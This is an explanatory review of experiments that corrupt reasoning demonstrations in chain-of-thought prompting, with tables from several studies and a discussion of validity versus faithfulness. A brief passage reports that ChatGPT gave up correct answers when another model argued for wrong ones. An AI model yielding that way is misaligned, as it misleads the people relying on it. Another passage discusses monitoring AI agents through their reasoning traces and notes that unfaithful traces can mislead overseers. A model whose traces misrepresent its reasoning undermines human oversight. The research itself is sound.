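# What demonstration ablations show about which parts of a reasoning trace matter

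## Reasoning demonstrations and how ablations test them

A language model takes some text and produces likely next words. People often get it to do a particular task by writing a prompt that contains a few solved examples followed by the question they want answered. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described this method, few-shot prompting, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They contrasted it with fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on thousands of examples and so change its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so the model has only the examples in the prompt (typically ten to a hundred in that paper) to work from.

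Each solved example is called a demonstration. In standard prompting, a demonstration is a question and its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds a few sentences of working, called a rationale, between the two. The word problem below is slightly reworded from the running example in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022).

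| Part | Standard demonstration | Chain-of-thought demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. They eat 35. How many remain? | The same |
| Rationale | None | The sisters start with 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates. They eat 35, and 74 − 35 = 39. |
| Answer | 39 | 39 |

After several of these, the prompt ends with a new question. The model answers it straight away if the demonstrations had no rationales, but otherwise first writes some working of its own, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. On GSM8K, a standard set of maths word problems, eight demonstrations with rationales more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models that Wei and colleagues tried. Models with far fewer than 100 billion weights gained nothing, and their traces were fluent but illogical.

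Since 2022, researchers have deliberately corrupted the rationales in demonstrations to test whether they help because the model learns from them how to reason. If so, bad reasoning in the demonstrations should lower accuracy. Accuracy has often fallen much less than expected, but how surprising this is depends on what the researchers corrupted and how they measured the loss.

### What an ablation changes and what it leaves alone

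An ablation is an experiment that removes or spoils one property of something and measures what changes. Wei and colleagues ran the first ablations on rationales, to test three rival explanations of their own result. The first explanation was that a rationale helps only because it gets the model to write down the right equation. Demonstrations with an equation and no words helped little on GSM8K, though they did help on problems of one or two steps. The second was that any extra text helps, because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it writes. To test this, they replaced the working with a row of dots, as many as there were characters in the equation. The third was that a rationale only helps the model recall relevant knowledge, in which case it should work just as well after the answer, so they moved it there. With either the dots or the late rationale,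 accuracy was about the same as with standard prompting.

The row of dots is a good example of a control because it removes all the content and keeps some of the length. The dots match only the length of the equation, and a full rationale is much longer, so the result counts against the extra-computation explanation but doesn't fully rule it out.

To attribute a drop in accuracy to the spoiled property, the experimenter has to keep everything else the same: the model, the test questions, the number of demonstrations, their questions and their order. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the examples alone moved GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 per cent on a sentiment task, though order made much less difference with their own arithmetic prompts. The size of the test set also matters. Wang and colleagues used 800 questions from GSM8K and 125 from Bamboogle, a set of factual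 questions that take more than one step. An accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points on 800 questions and about 4.5 on 125, so a small drop on the smaller set is very weak evidence of a real effect.

Some properties of a demonstration can't be changed without changing others. For example, if an ablation replaces Leah's 32 and 42 with other numbers throughout the rationale, either the arithmetic stops working or the answer is no longer 39.

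Much of this work is patterned on an ablation of labels in demonstrations that contained no reasoning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 demonstrations of a classification or multiple-choice task, such as reviews marked positive or negative, and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. The tests covered 26 datasets and six models, each with two ways of extracting a prediction. Scores nearly always fell by 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated body of text lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tested. They interpreted these results to mean that demonstrations show a model what the inputs look like, which labels it can choose from and how to lay out the reply, while the ability to do the task comes from its original training. This is elicitation, in which the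 prompt brings out something the model can already do instead of teaching it something new.

Their finding was an average, and individual results varied widely. Min and colleagues noted a loss of nearly 14 points on one set of financial phrases. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a direct reply, reported a gap of as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels for GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on a hate-speech dataset. The reply also found that where labels seemed not to matter, the model often did poorly even with correct ones. If a model gains nothing from its demonstrations, corrupting them removes no benefit.

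### Two ways to score the damage

This is why an ablation needs a baseline as well as an intact prompt to compare with. For rationales the usual baseline is standard prompting. Take some invented figures: a model gets 20 per cent of questions right with standard prompting, 50 per cent with intact rationales and 44 per cent with spoiled ones. One way to report the result is the raw ratio:

raw ratio = ablated ÷ full = 44 ÷ 50 = 88%

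The other is the share of gain retained, which counts only the improvement over the baseline:

share of gain retained = (ablated − baseline) ÷ (full − baseline) = (44 − 20) ÷ (50 − 20) = 80%

Here the two measures are close. If the baseline were 40 and the other numbers stayed the same, the raw ratio would still be 88 per cent, but the share of gain retained would drop to 4 ÷ 10, or 40 per cent. The raw ratio overstates how well a spoiled rationale works because it includes all the questions the model would have got right with no rationale. Even a worthless rationale that left the model at its baseline of 40 would have a raw ratio of 80 per cent. The headline figure from Wang and colleagues, that invalid rationales achieve "over 80-90%" of normal performance, is a raw ratio.

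The share of gain retained is unreliable when the full gain is small. With a baseline of 48 and a full score of 50, an ablated score of 49 gives 50 per cent and an ablated score of 47 gives minus 50 per cent. Those ablated scores are only 2 points apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 800 questions. Neither percentage is much use unless it is reported with the baseline, full and ablated accuracies.

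*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* uses a measure closely related to the second score. Its "ground-truth label effect ratio" is (correct − random) ÷ (correct − none), using the scores with correct labels, with random labels and with no demonstrations. This equals one minus the share of gain retained, with an empty prompt as the baseline. The paper divides by the gain because the same drop means different things at different starting levels. With random labels, for example, GPT-J scored 28 per cent on one dataset and 54 per cent on another. The paper also clips the ratio to lie between 0 and 1, so readers can't see when demonstrations with random labels did worse than no demonstrations.

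Then there is the choice of baseline, which can change the whole reading of a result. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, ran one version of GPT-3 on GSM8K with several prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 10.4 |
| Eight standard demonstrations | 15.6 |
| No demonstrations, plus "Let's think step by step" | 40.7 |
| Eight chain-of-thought demonstrations | 48.7 |

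Rationales add 33.1 points over standard prompting. One generic step-by-step sentence, with no example of reasoning in the prompt, adds 25.1 points, or 76 per cent of that gain. So a prompt full of spoiled rationales that keeps three quarters of the gain may have done no more than get the model to write out steps. Comparing it with standard prompting shows whether spoiled rationales are better than none, but not whether the improvement comes from their content or just from getting the model to write. The step-by-step sentence is a better baseline for that question, and it leaves only 8 points for the content of the demonstrations to explain.

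The baseline, a model's score without a written trace, also varies from one model to the next. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without a written trace. As the score without a trace approaches the score with one, the gain from the trace shrinks, and any share of that gain becomes harder to measure.

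### Three places to put the same mistake

Suppose someone writes 32 + 42 = 64 in Leah's problem. What the slip can reveal depends on where it sits.

When the mistake is in a demonstration, the problem about Leah is only an example, and the model has to answer a different question, such as one about bus passengers. The mistake lowers accuracy if the model imitates it or if it disrupts the model's reasoning in some other way. Corrupting demonstrations therefore tests whether a model with fixed weights needs correct examples in its prompt to reason well.

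A demonstration may instead be part of the training data, as one of thousands of worked problems on which developers fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning on it changes the model's weights, so its effects last after training. Corrupting the reasoning traces in this data tests what a model learns from written reasoning, and whether the steps have to be correct for it to learn to solve problems.

An experimenter can also edit the model's own trace to test whether its answer depends on what the trace contains. Suppose the model is solving Leah's problem, and the experimenter changes 74 to 64 halfway through the trace and lets the model continue. If the model answers 29, its answer followed the altered text. If it answers 39, it either corrected the error or never relied on that line.

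A result about one of these does not carry over to the others. A model can answer correctly despite a mistake in a demonstration and still follow a mistake in its own working to the wrong answer. Some experiments also disturb two of them at once. When Wei and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the demonstrations with dots, the model wrote dots too, so it lost both the example of reasoning and its own working. We can't tell from the drop in accuracy which loss caused it. When a model sees a spoiled demonstration but still writes a normal trace, only the demonstration has changed.

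### Valid, useful, faithful

A rationale or trace can be "right" in three senses. It is valid if each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and the steps lead to the answer. Anyone who knows the subject can check this by reading it. It is useful to the model if the model answers more accurately with it than without it, which takes an experiment to establish. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that actually produced the answer.

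A trace can easily be valid or faithful without being both. A model that met Leah's problem in training might recall the answer, 39, and then write out correct sums that played no part in producing it. That trace is valid but unfaithful. If a model writes 64 and then answers 29 because of it, the trace is invalid but faithful on this point, since the written error led to the wrong answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which Google's LaMDA model had reached the correct answer and found 48 of them logically sound; the other two had reached it by coincidence. This is good evidence of validity, but it doesn't show whether the traces were faithful. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling the trace "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour but noting that fully describing the computation behind an answer remains an unsolved problem.

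Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They argue that people cannot evaluate faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect how the program reached its prediction, it may be worse than one nobody believes.

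People who oversee AI systems are in something like the judge's position. A second language model now commonly reviews an AI agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In the tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the monitors that could read traces did better than those that saw only actions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring reasoning traces as one safeguard among several, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may not last.

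Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree instead of treating it as yes-or-no, because a short explanation of a large computation always leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. Grading is hard because nobody can observe the model's reasoning process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and can produce different results across tasks and models. One such test is to edit a trace while the model is still writing it. Corrupting a demonstration doesn't test faithfulness, because it measures only how useful that demonstration was to the model.

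## Demonstrations with invalid reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a model learns to reason from rationales is to make their reasoning wrong, as Wang and colleagues did in late 2022. They argued that, intuitively, invalid rationales might do even worse than no rationale, because the model would learn to reason badly from them.

### Breaking the logic and keeping the rest

Wang and colleagues divide a rationale into two parts. The bridging objects are the numbers and equations (or, in a factual question, the names) that a solver has to pass through to reach the answer. The language template is the wording around them. They rewrote both by hand in every demonstration: eight maths problems for GSM8K and four factual questions for Bamboogle. They kept the opening sentences that restate facts from the question and changed what came after, so that the later steps no longer led to the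 answer. Leah's problem turned out like this:

| Step | Valid rationale | Invalid rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the question | Leah has 32, her sister 42 | The same |
| First new step | 32 + 42 = 74 in total | 42 − 32 = 10, so the sister has 10 more |
| Next step | 74 − 35 = 39 left | 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39 left |
| Answer | 39 | 39 |

The sister does have 10 more chocolates than Leah, but this difference doesn't help find how many they have left together. The next step adds the 35 chocolates they ate to the difference, which gives 45, a number with no meaning in the story. The 6 appears nowhere in the question or the earlier steps and serves only to turn 45 into 39.

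The other maths rationales work in much the same way. One adds six made-up workers to a grove so that 36 trees can be divided by 6. The arithmetic in all eight rationales is correct, but there are mistakes in the choice of calculations and the source of some numbers. The prompt still contains accurate arithmetic, in a sensible order, about the people and things in the question.

The invalid rationales for factual questions move to the wrong subject. One question asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah. The valid rationale names his son, Krishna Shah, and then Krishna's child, Rudra Shah. The invalid one names Dambar's kingdom, then its founder, then a child of the founder called Rudra Shah. Another question asks why the founder of the fashion line Versus died. The founder, Gianni Versace, was shot, but the invalid rationale dates the line to 2009, notes that Michael Jackson died of intoxication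 that year, and answers "Intoxication".

One of the eight maths demonstrations ends with a wrong answer (it leaves a man with 37 golf balls instead of 33), as do two of the four factual demonstrations used for Bamboogle. The maths result is therefore close to a pure test of invalid reasoning, while the Bamboogle result tests invalid reasoning together with some wrong answers. If the wrong answers did any harm, invalid reasoning alone would have lowered the Bamboogle score by less than the published drop.

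### The size of the loss

Wang and colleagues mainly used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They also tested its successor, text-davinci-003, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM fine-tuned on worked reasoning for both kinds of task. The GSM8K scores below are percentages of correct answers. The Bamboogle scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit to an answer that overlaps with the correct one.

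| Model | Test | Standard | Valid | Invalid | Raw ratio | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 81% | 73% |
| text-davinci-002 | Bamboogle | 20.6 | 45.2 | 39.4 | 87% | 76% |
| PaLM | GSM8K | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 86% | 76% |
| PaLM | Bamboogle | 31.0 | 54.8 | 46.1 | 84% | 63% |
| text-davinci-003 | GSM8K | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 94% | 92% |
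| text-davinci-003 | Bamboogle | 25.1 | 59.5 | 56.4 | 95% | 91% |
| Flan-PaLM | GSM8K | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 101% | 101% |
| Flan-PaLM | Bamboogle | 36.5 | 56.9 | 52.8 | 93% | 80% |

Text-davinci-002 kept about three quarters of its gain with invalid rationales, which is a large share, though smaller than the raw ratios suggest. PaLM lost more than a third of its gain on Bamboogle, even though its raw ratio was 84 per cent. Text-davinci-003 lost under a tenth of its gain on both tests, and Flan-PaLM lost none on GSM8K.

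Wang and colleagues also scored the traces by counting how many of the intermediate numbers or names needed for a solution appeared in them. With invalid demonstrations, text-davinci-002's score fell from 43.9 to 39.8 per cent on GSM8K and from 45.2 to 44.4 per cent on Bamboogle, so the model kept over 90 per cent of its normal performance on this measure. That figure is also a raw ratio. The share of the gain over standard prompting can't be calculated here, because standard prompting produces no trace to score.

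They conclude that there is "a low chance for any systematic difference" between the two prompts, but their counts don't support this for accuracy. On 196 of the 800 GSM8K questions, one prompt led to the right answer and the other didn't. The invalid prompt was the correct one on 62 of these, and the other prompt on 134. The rest of the table can be calculated from the two accuracies.

| | Right with invalid rationales | Wrong with invalid rationales |
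|---|---|---|
| Right with valid rationales | 254 | 134 |
| Wrong with valid rationales | 62 | 350 |

If validity made no difference, the 196 disagreements should split about 98 to 98, with a standard deviation of 7. The observed split of 134 to 62 is about five standard deviations from even, which would happen by chance less than once in a million tries. So the loss on GSM8K is real, though modest. The 20 disagreements on Bamboogle split 14 to 6 in the same direction, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12 per cent of the time.

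Wang and colleagues see the 62 reversals as further evidence that valid demonstrations and good answers are only loosely connected. This is hard to judge without knowing how often two valid prompts produce different results, because almost any change to a prompt will correct some answers and spoil others. However, when they tidied up the original valid rationales before the experiment, accuracy moved only from 48.1 to 48.5 per cent, far less than the nine-point fall.

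The model made similar kinds of mistakes whether the rationales in its demonstrations were valid or invalid. Wang and colleagues looked at 20 questions that the model got wrong only with invalid rationales, and found 4 calculation errors, 7 missing steps and 9 misunderstandings of the question. For 20 questions that it got wrong only with valid rationales, the counts were 4, 5 and 11. Invalid rationales also lowered accuracy by about the same amount on short and long problems. They seem to have made the model somewhat less reliable without making it fail in a new way, although 20 questions per group would reveal only a large change.

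### Valid traces after invalid examples

Wang and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 eight examples of nonsensical working and found that its traces generally looked indistinguishable from those it wrote after valid examples. When the final answer was right, the trace almost always reached it through sound steps. They also read 20 random traces from each type of chain-of-thought prompt they tested. Whenever one of these traces contained a correct intermediate number or name, the wording around it was correct too.

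This largely explains why accuracy held up. The method in Leah's invalid rationale is to combine some numbers and then pick whatever last step gives 39, which works only if you already know the answer. A model that imitated this method on a new question would have no target answer and would almost always be wrong. Text-davinci-002 kept most of its gain only because it didn't reason the way the examples did.

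Wang and colleagues point out that this can also count as a failure. If the task is to write invalid reasoning about the question, as all the examples do, the model didn't pick up the task. They worry that models may rely too much on what they learned in training and ignore important information in the prompt.

The model's own traces were largely sound, so the experiment can't show that a model reaches correct answers through bad reasoning of its own, and the result isn't evidence that reasoning traces don't need to make sense.

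### Twenty-three harder tasks

Critics objected that this early work covered only a few, fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) tried to resolve this objection by using BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen from more than 200 partly because no model in the original reports had beaten the average human rater on them. The tasks include working out dates, following directions and evaluating logical expressions.

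Schaeffer and colleagues compared three prompts on each task: one that asked for the answer directly, one with three valid rationales, and one with three invalid rationales that still ended in the correct answer. They wrote each invalid rationale once and did not try to improve its performance.

In one of their demonstrations, the task is to evaluate "not ( ( not not True ) )". The two inner "nots" cancel out, which leaves "not True", or False. The invalid rationale drops one "not" and then another on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives, which again leaves "not True". Each deletion reverses the value of the expression, so the two errors cancel and the answer is still False. The rationale also keeps the valid version's correct statement of the order of operations, so it still contains some useful instruction.

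Averaged over the 23 tasks, valid rationales did best, invalid ones did nearly as well, and both beat asking for the answer directly. "Equivalent" in the title is therefore a slight exaggeration. Schaeffer and colleagues report the averages only in charts, so the exact share of the gain that invalid rationales produced cannot be calculated.

Results varied widely from task to task, and none of the three prompts was consistently best. Some of this variation must be noise, since each task had only about 200 to 250 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3 points at an accuracy near 50 per cent. More importantly, the gain from valid rationales came mostly from the algorithmic tasks, such as logical expressions, while on the natural-language tasks valid rationales helped little or lowered accuracy. Averaging over all the tasks therefore makes valid and invalid rationales look closer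 than they are on the tasks where reasoning helps.

The study answers the objection about the number and difficulty of tasks, but Schaeffer and colleagues had the resources to test only one model. They chose Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, because it had done better on these tasks than the alternatives. They also scored only final answers, so their results don't show whether Codex wrote valid traces after invalid examples, as text-davinci-002 did.

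While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found mistakes in the published rationales for at least three of the tasks. Earlier researchers had written these rationales and used them as valid. In one, −41 × −3 turns into −61 × −3 without explanation, and the rationale still gives 123, the correct product of the original numbers. Another puts a walker at the wrong coordinates. The third mistake is only a misspelt name, "Vine" for "Vina". The people who wrote the prompts accepted all three corrections. Schaeffer and colleagues take the mistakes as a hint that demonstrations don't have to be logically correct. The hint is weak, because one mistake among mostly sound examples is a much smaller change than rewriting every rationale to be invalid. But the mistakes do show that prompts labelled "valid" in published comparisons sometimes contain invalid reasoning.

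### ChatGPT and GPT-4

In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) ran a similar check on newer models as part of an experiment on whether ChatGPT would stick to a correct answer when someone argued against it. For two of their tests, they put demonstrations in the prompt to get the model's initial answer but left them out of the debate that followed. If the demonstrations had taught the model how to reason, it would have lost that help during the debate. To rule this out, they replaced the valid rationales with invalid ones.

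The GSM8K demonstrations reused the invalid rationales from 2022. For PrOntoQA, a test of formal logic, ChatGPT was prompted to write invalid solutions that led to wrong answers.

| Model | Test | Valid rationales (%) | Invalid rationales (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GSM8K | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| ChatGPT | PrOntoQA | 76.8 | 74.3 |

With 600 GSM8K questions and 400 from PrOntoQA, chance could easily account for all three differences. The same invalid maths rationales had caused a nine-point loss in text-davinci-002, but that loss did not recur.

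There is no score for standard prompting here, so we can't tell how much the demonstrations helped, and it may have been very little. Wang, Yue and Sun noticed that ChatGPT often wrote out its reasoning without being asked, and they had added the demonstrations mainly to make its answers tidier and easier to mark. If valid demonstrations only made the answers tidier, invalid ones could have done so just as well.

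ChatGPT ignored invalid reasoning in the demonstrations, but in the debates it often accepted invalid reasoning about the question it was answering. A second copy of ChatGPT, playing the user, argued for a wrong solution to a problem that the first copy had already solved. Each debate took place twice, with a different side speaking first each time. On 41.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems, ChatGPT accepted a wrong answer in at least one of the two debates. GPT-4 did so on 32 per cent of a smaller sample.

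### Showing mistakes as mistakes

In all these experiments, the prompt presents invalid rationales as if they were correct. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead labelled them as wrong in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. Each of their four demonstrations gives a question, a correct explanation and then a wrong one. They generated the wrong explanations automatically by shuffling the numbers, equations or names in the correct ones. In one example, a man writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The correct explanation concludes that he writes 12 × 52 = 624 pages a year. The wrong one starts with that equation and claims he writes each friend 624 pages a week.

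"Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting" tested demonstrations that pair a correct explanation with a wrong one. Adding the wrong explanations raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on all seven datasets tested, by 4 to 16 points. Accuracy rose from 69.2 to 79.0 per cent on GSM8K and from 40.8 to 56.8 per cent on Bamboogle. In a preliminary test, using the hand-written invalid rationales from 2022 as the wrong explanations also helped, but less than using shuffled or irrelevant ones.

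Part of the improvement probably comes from a weak baseline. On three of the seven datasets, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did worse than standard prompting. The GSM8K baseline of 69.2 per cent is also well below the 77.3 per cent that Wang, Yue and Sun got with valid demonstrations. Both studies apparently used the same version of the model, since that paper's tests ran in April and May 2023 and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page dates the announcement of the next version to June. With invalid rationales and no warning label, Wang, Yue and Sun got 79.2 per cent, which is as good as the contrastive result. The two studies used different prompts and question samples, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it raises doubts about how much the labelled mistakes contributed.

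Later studies found smaller effects. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) placed real mistakes by weaker models next to correct solutions. Across seven models and four maths datasets, this improved accuracy on new problems by an average of 1.6 points over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Individual results ranged from a gain of almost 11 points to a loss of more than 7. Because the mistakes made the prompt longer, they also compared it with a prompt of similar length containing fourteen correct examples instead of eight. The prompt with mistakes did better in more than 80 per cent of these comparisons, which covered marking and correcting solutions as well as solving problems.

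In *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, Cui, He and colleagues (2024) added an explanation of each mistake. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained between 1 and 5 points on five tests, but the stronger GPT-4o-mini gained less than 2 on each. Without the explanations, GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse on two of the tests than it did with no mistakes in the prompt. Alazraki and colleagues, however, found that explanations made models slightly worse at solving problems. These effects are too small and inconsistent to make clear whether explanations help.

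Contrastive prompts always include a valid rationale as well, so they can't isolate the effect of the label. But they make it harder to argue that models cannot use information about whether a rationale is valid. Models may make little use of that information when the prompt doesn't point it out.

### What the surviving accuracy can establish

The experiments give good evidence that these models could solve such problems without valid examples in the prompt. It is less clear that the invalid rationales did more than get the model to write out steps. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 scored 39.5 per cent with eight invalid rationales, slightly less than the 40.7 that Kojima and colleagues got from it with only the step-by-step sentence. Valid rationales gave almost the same result in both studies, so comparing the two seems fair. Invalid rationales kept 73 per cent of the gain that valid rationales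 gave over standard prompting, but none of the gain over the step-by-step sentence.

Validity could matter a great deal to the small part of the gain that depends on the demonstrations' content. The BIG-Bench Hard prompts can't separate the effect of that content from the effect of the step-by-step sentence, because the valid and invalid rationales both begin with that sentence and the direct-answer prompt doesn't include it.

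The invalid rationales kept the topic, the order and the arithmetic intact. Wang and colleagues found that disturbing the topic or the order reduced text-davinci-002's performance much more than making the reasoning invalid. The experiments do not show that the other properties of a rationale are dispensable, or that validity is the only one it can lose with little effect on performance.

Another limit is that the models had seen this kind of problem before. Wang and colleagues stress that their findings don't rule out learning to reason from examples in a prompt, but they do show that success on familiar tasks is poor evidence of it. In the theoretical half of their paper, Cui and colleagues analysed a model that does have to learn from the examples. It was a very small transformer, the type of network used in language models, and its task was artificial. Each example consists of an input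 *x*, an intermediate value *z* = *β*·*x* and a final value *y*, which is *z* plus some noise. The hidden rule *β* changes with every prompt, so the model can only find it from the examples. Adding further errors to the final values in the examples made almost no difference, while errors in the intermediate values made its predictions clearly worse. GSM8K is different because a language model can already do the arithmetic before it sees the examples.

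The results also come from older models. Wang and colleagues published theirs at the ACL conference in July 2023, and the OpenAI models in these invalid-rationale experiments are no longer in general use. According to OpenAI, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 shut down in January 2024, the early GPT-3.5-Turbo in September 2024 and the original GPT-4 in March 2026. Codex was also unavailable by January 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues ruled out PaLM, noting that outside researchers couldn't query it even in 2023.

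Repeating the experiment on current models would not be straightforward, because valid demonstrations now often don't improve performance. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples no longer improved the mathematical reasoning of strong models and mainly affected the format of their answers. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), worked examples from the datasets significantly lowered the accuracy of models specialised for reasoning.

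## Demonstrations stripped of numbers, wording, order or relevance

Researchers have also disrupted properties that invalid rationales keep, such as topic and order, and have removed numbers, wording or individual steps. Many of these changes hurt performance more than invalid logic did, but the size of the effect varied a lot between models, and several experiments disrupted two properties at once.

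### Equations, dots and late reasoning

Wei and colleagues published exact figures for their three ablations on the 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on three easier sets of maths problems, many of which take only one or two steps.

| Demonstrations | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
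| Full rationale | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Row of dots | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Rationale after the answer | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |

Equations without words kept none of the gain on GSM8K, but 78 per cent of it on SVAMP and 89 per cent on ASDiv. An equation seems to be enough when the model can read it straight off the question. In one GSM8K problem where LaMDA couldn't, someone playing ping pong scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25 per cent more in the next 20. After full rationales, LaMDA worked out that the second score was 5 and the total 9. After equation-only demonstrations it wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points. (It also got the sum wrong. The expression equals 9, which happens to be the right answer.)

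The dots never beat standard prompting on these four sets. Moving the rationale to after the answer is a more informative test, because the model still reads all of the valid reasoning but no longer writes its own working before answering. This removed nearly all of the gain. On a task of joining the last letters of two words, LaMDA scored 77.5 per cent with full rationales, 5.8 with standard prompting and 0 with rationales after the answer. The reasoning in the prompt therefore helped LaMDA almost entirely by getting it to write its own working, which suggests that damage to a demonstration matters mainly when it carries over into that working.

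Wei and colleagues also measured how much accuracy varies between valid rationales. Three people independently wrote rationales for the same questions, and LaMDA's GSM8K scores were 14.3, 15.5 and 17.6 per cent. The scores were 99.6, 77.5 and 71.4 per cent on a task where the model has to work out whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. Many ablations test only one version of each altered prompt, so on a task like this a drop of 20 points could come from the phrasing alone.

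### Symbols, patterns and text

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) split rationales into three parts. Symbols are the things the model reasons about, such as numbers, dates or athletes' names. Patterns are either combinations of symbols, such as equations, or a fixed structure that makes the task clear. Text is everything else. They changed one part at a time and mainly tested the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. One of their maths demonstrations is about Shawn, who has 5 toys and gets 2 more from each parent. The examples below are slightly reworded.

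| Change | Example | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shawn had 5 toys. With 2 from each parent, that is 4 more. 5 + 4 = 9. | 27.4 | 100% |
| Greek letters for numbers | Shawn had α toys … α + λ = π. | 25.7 | 90% |
| Decimals for whole numbers | Shawn had 5.5 toys … 5.5 + 5 = 10.5. | 28.2 | 105% |
| Numbers deleted | | 12.0 | 11% |
| Equations deleted | Shawn had 5 toys. With 2 from each parent, that is 4 more. | 21.5 | 66% |
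| Words deleted | 5 + (2 × 2) = 9. | 10.0 | −1% |
| Unusual word order | With 5 toys, Shawn started … | 23.2 | 76% |
| Other people and objects | Teddy had 5 cookies … | 16.6 | 38% |
| Random text | | 3.0 | −41% |

Replacing the numbers in the demonstrations with Greek letters lowered the score very little, while deleting them removed nearly all the gain over standard prompting, which scored 10.1 per cent. The demonstrations seem to need something in those positions to show where numbers go, but not any particular values. Matching the kind of number to the question didn't help either. Of the 124 GSM8K questions that contain a decimal, PaLM solved 18 only with the original demonstrations and 6 only with the decimal ones.

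Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh concluded that the exact symbols mostly don't matter, which is too strong for some of their other tasks. In one of these, the model judges whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. The rationales name the person's sport and then check whether the activity belongs to it. Accuracy rose from 71.1 per cent with standard prompting to 93.7 per cent with normal rationales. When the demonstrations used invented athletes and activities such as juggling paper cups, accuracy reached only 79.7 per cent, which is 38 per cent of the gain from normal rationales.

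Replacing the activity with the word ACTIVITY hardly hurt accuracy, which was 92.1 per cent. Replacing the sport with SPORT lowered it to 64.6 per cent, worse than with no rationale. The question already contains the athlete and the activity, but the model has to supply the sport from memory, and these demonstrations no longer show that step. Something similar may have happened with date calculations, where writing DATE for every date kept only 43 per cent of the gain. A rationale in which today and tomorrow are both DATE doesn't show any calculation, whereas Greek letters still distinguish one number from another.

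The demonstrations for sorting lists of single digits produced the opposite surprise. Using larger numbers in them raised accuracy from 60.6 to 80.0 per cent. The questions never told the model to sort anything, and Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that larger numbers made the task easier to recognise. The improvement was erratic, however. They tried three orderings of the demonstrations, and accuracy rose by 31 points, 0 points and 28 points. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.33, which looks like an average of 0, 1 and 0 from three separate tests.)

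Wang and colleagues criticised these experiments because most of the altered rationales were still correct. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh changed 5 toys to 5.5 in a rationale, they made the same change in its question, so the demonstration was still valid, though its numbers were unusual. The experiment shows that the numbers in a demonstration needn't resemble those in the test questions, but not that the numbers in a rationale can differ from those in its own question.

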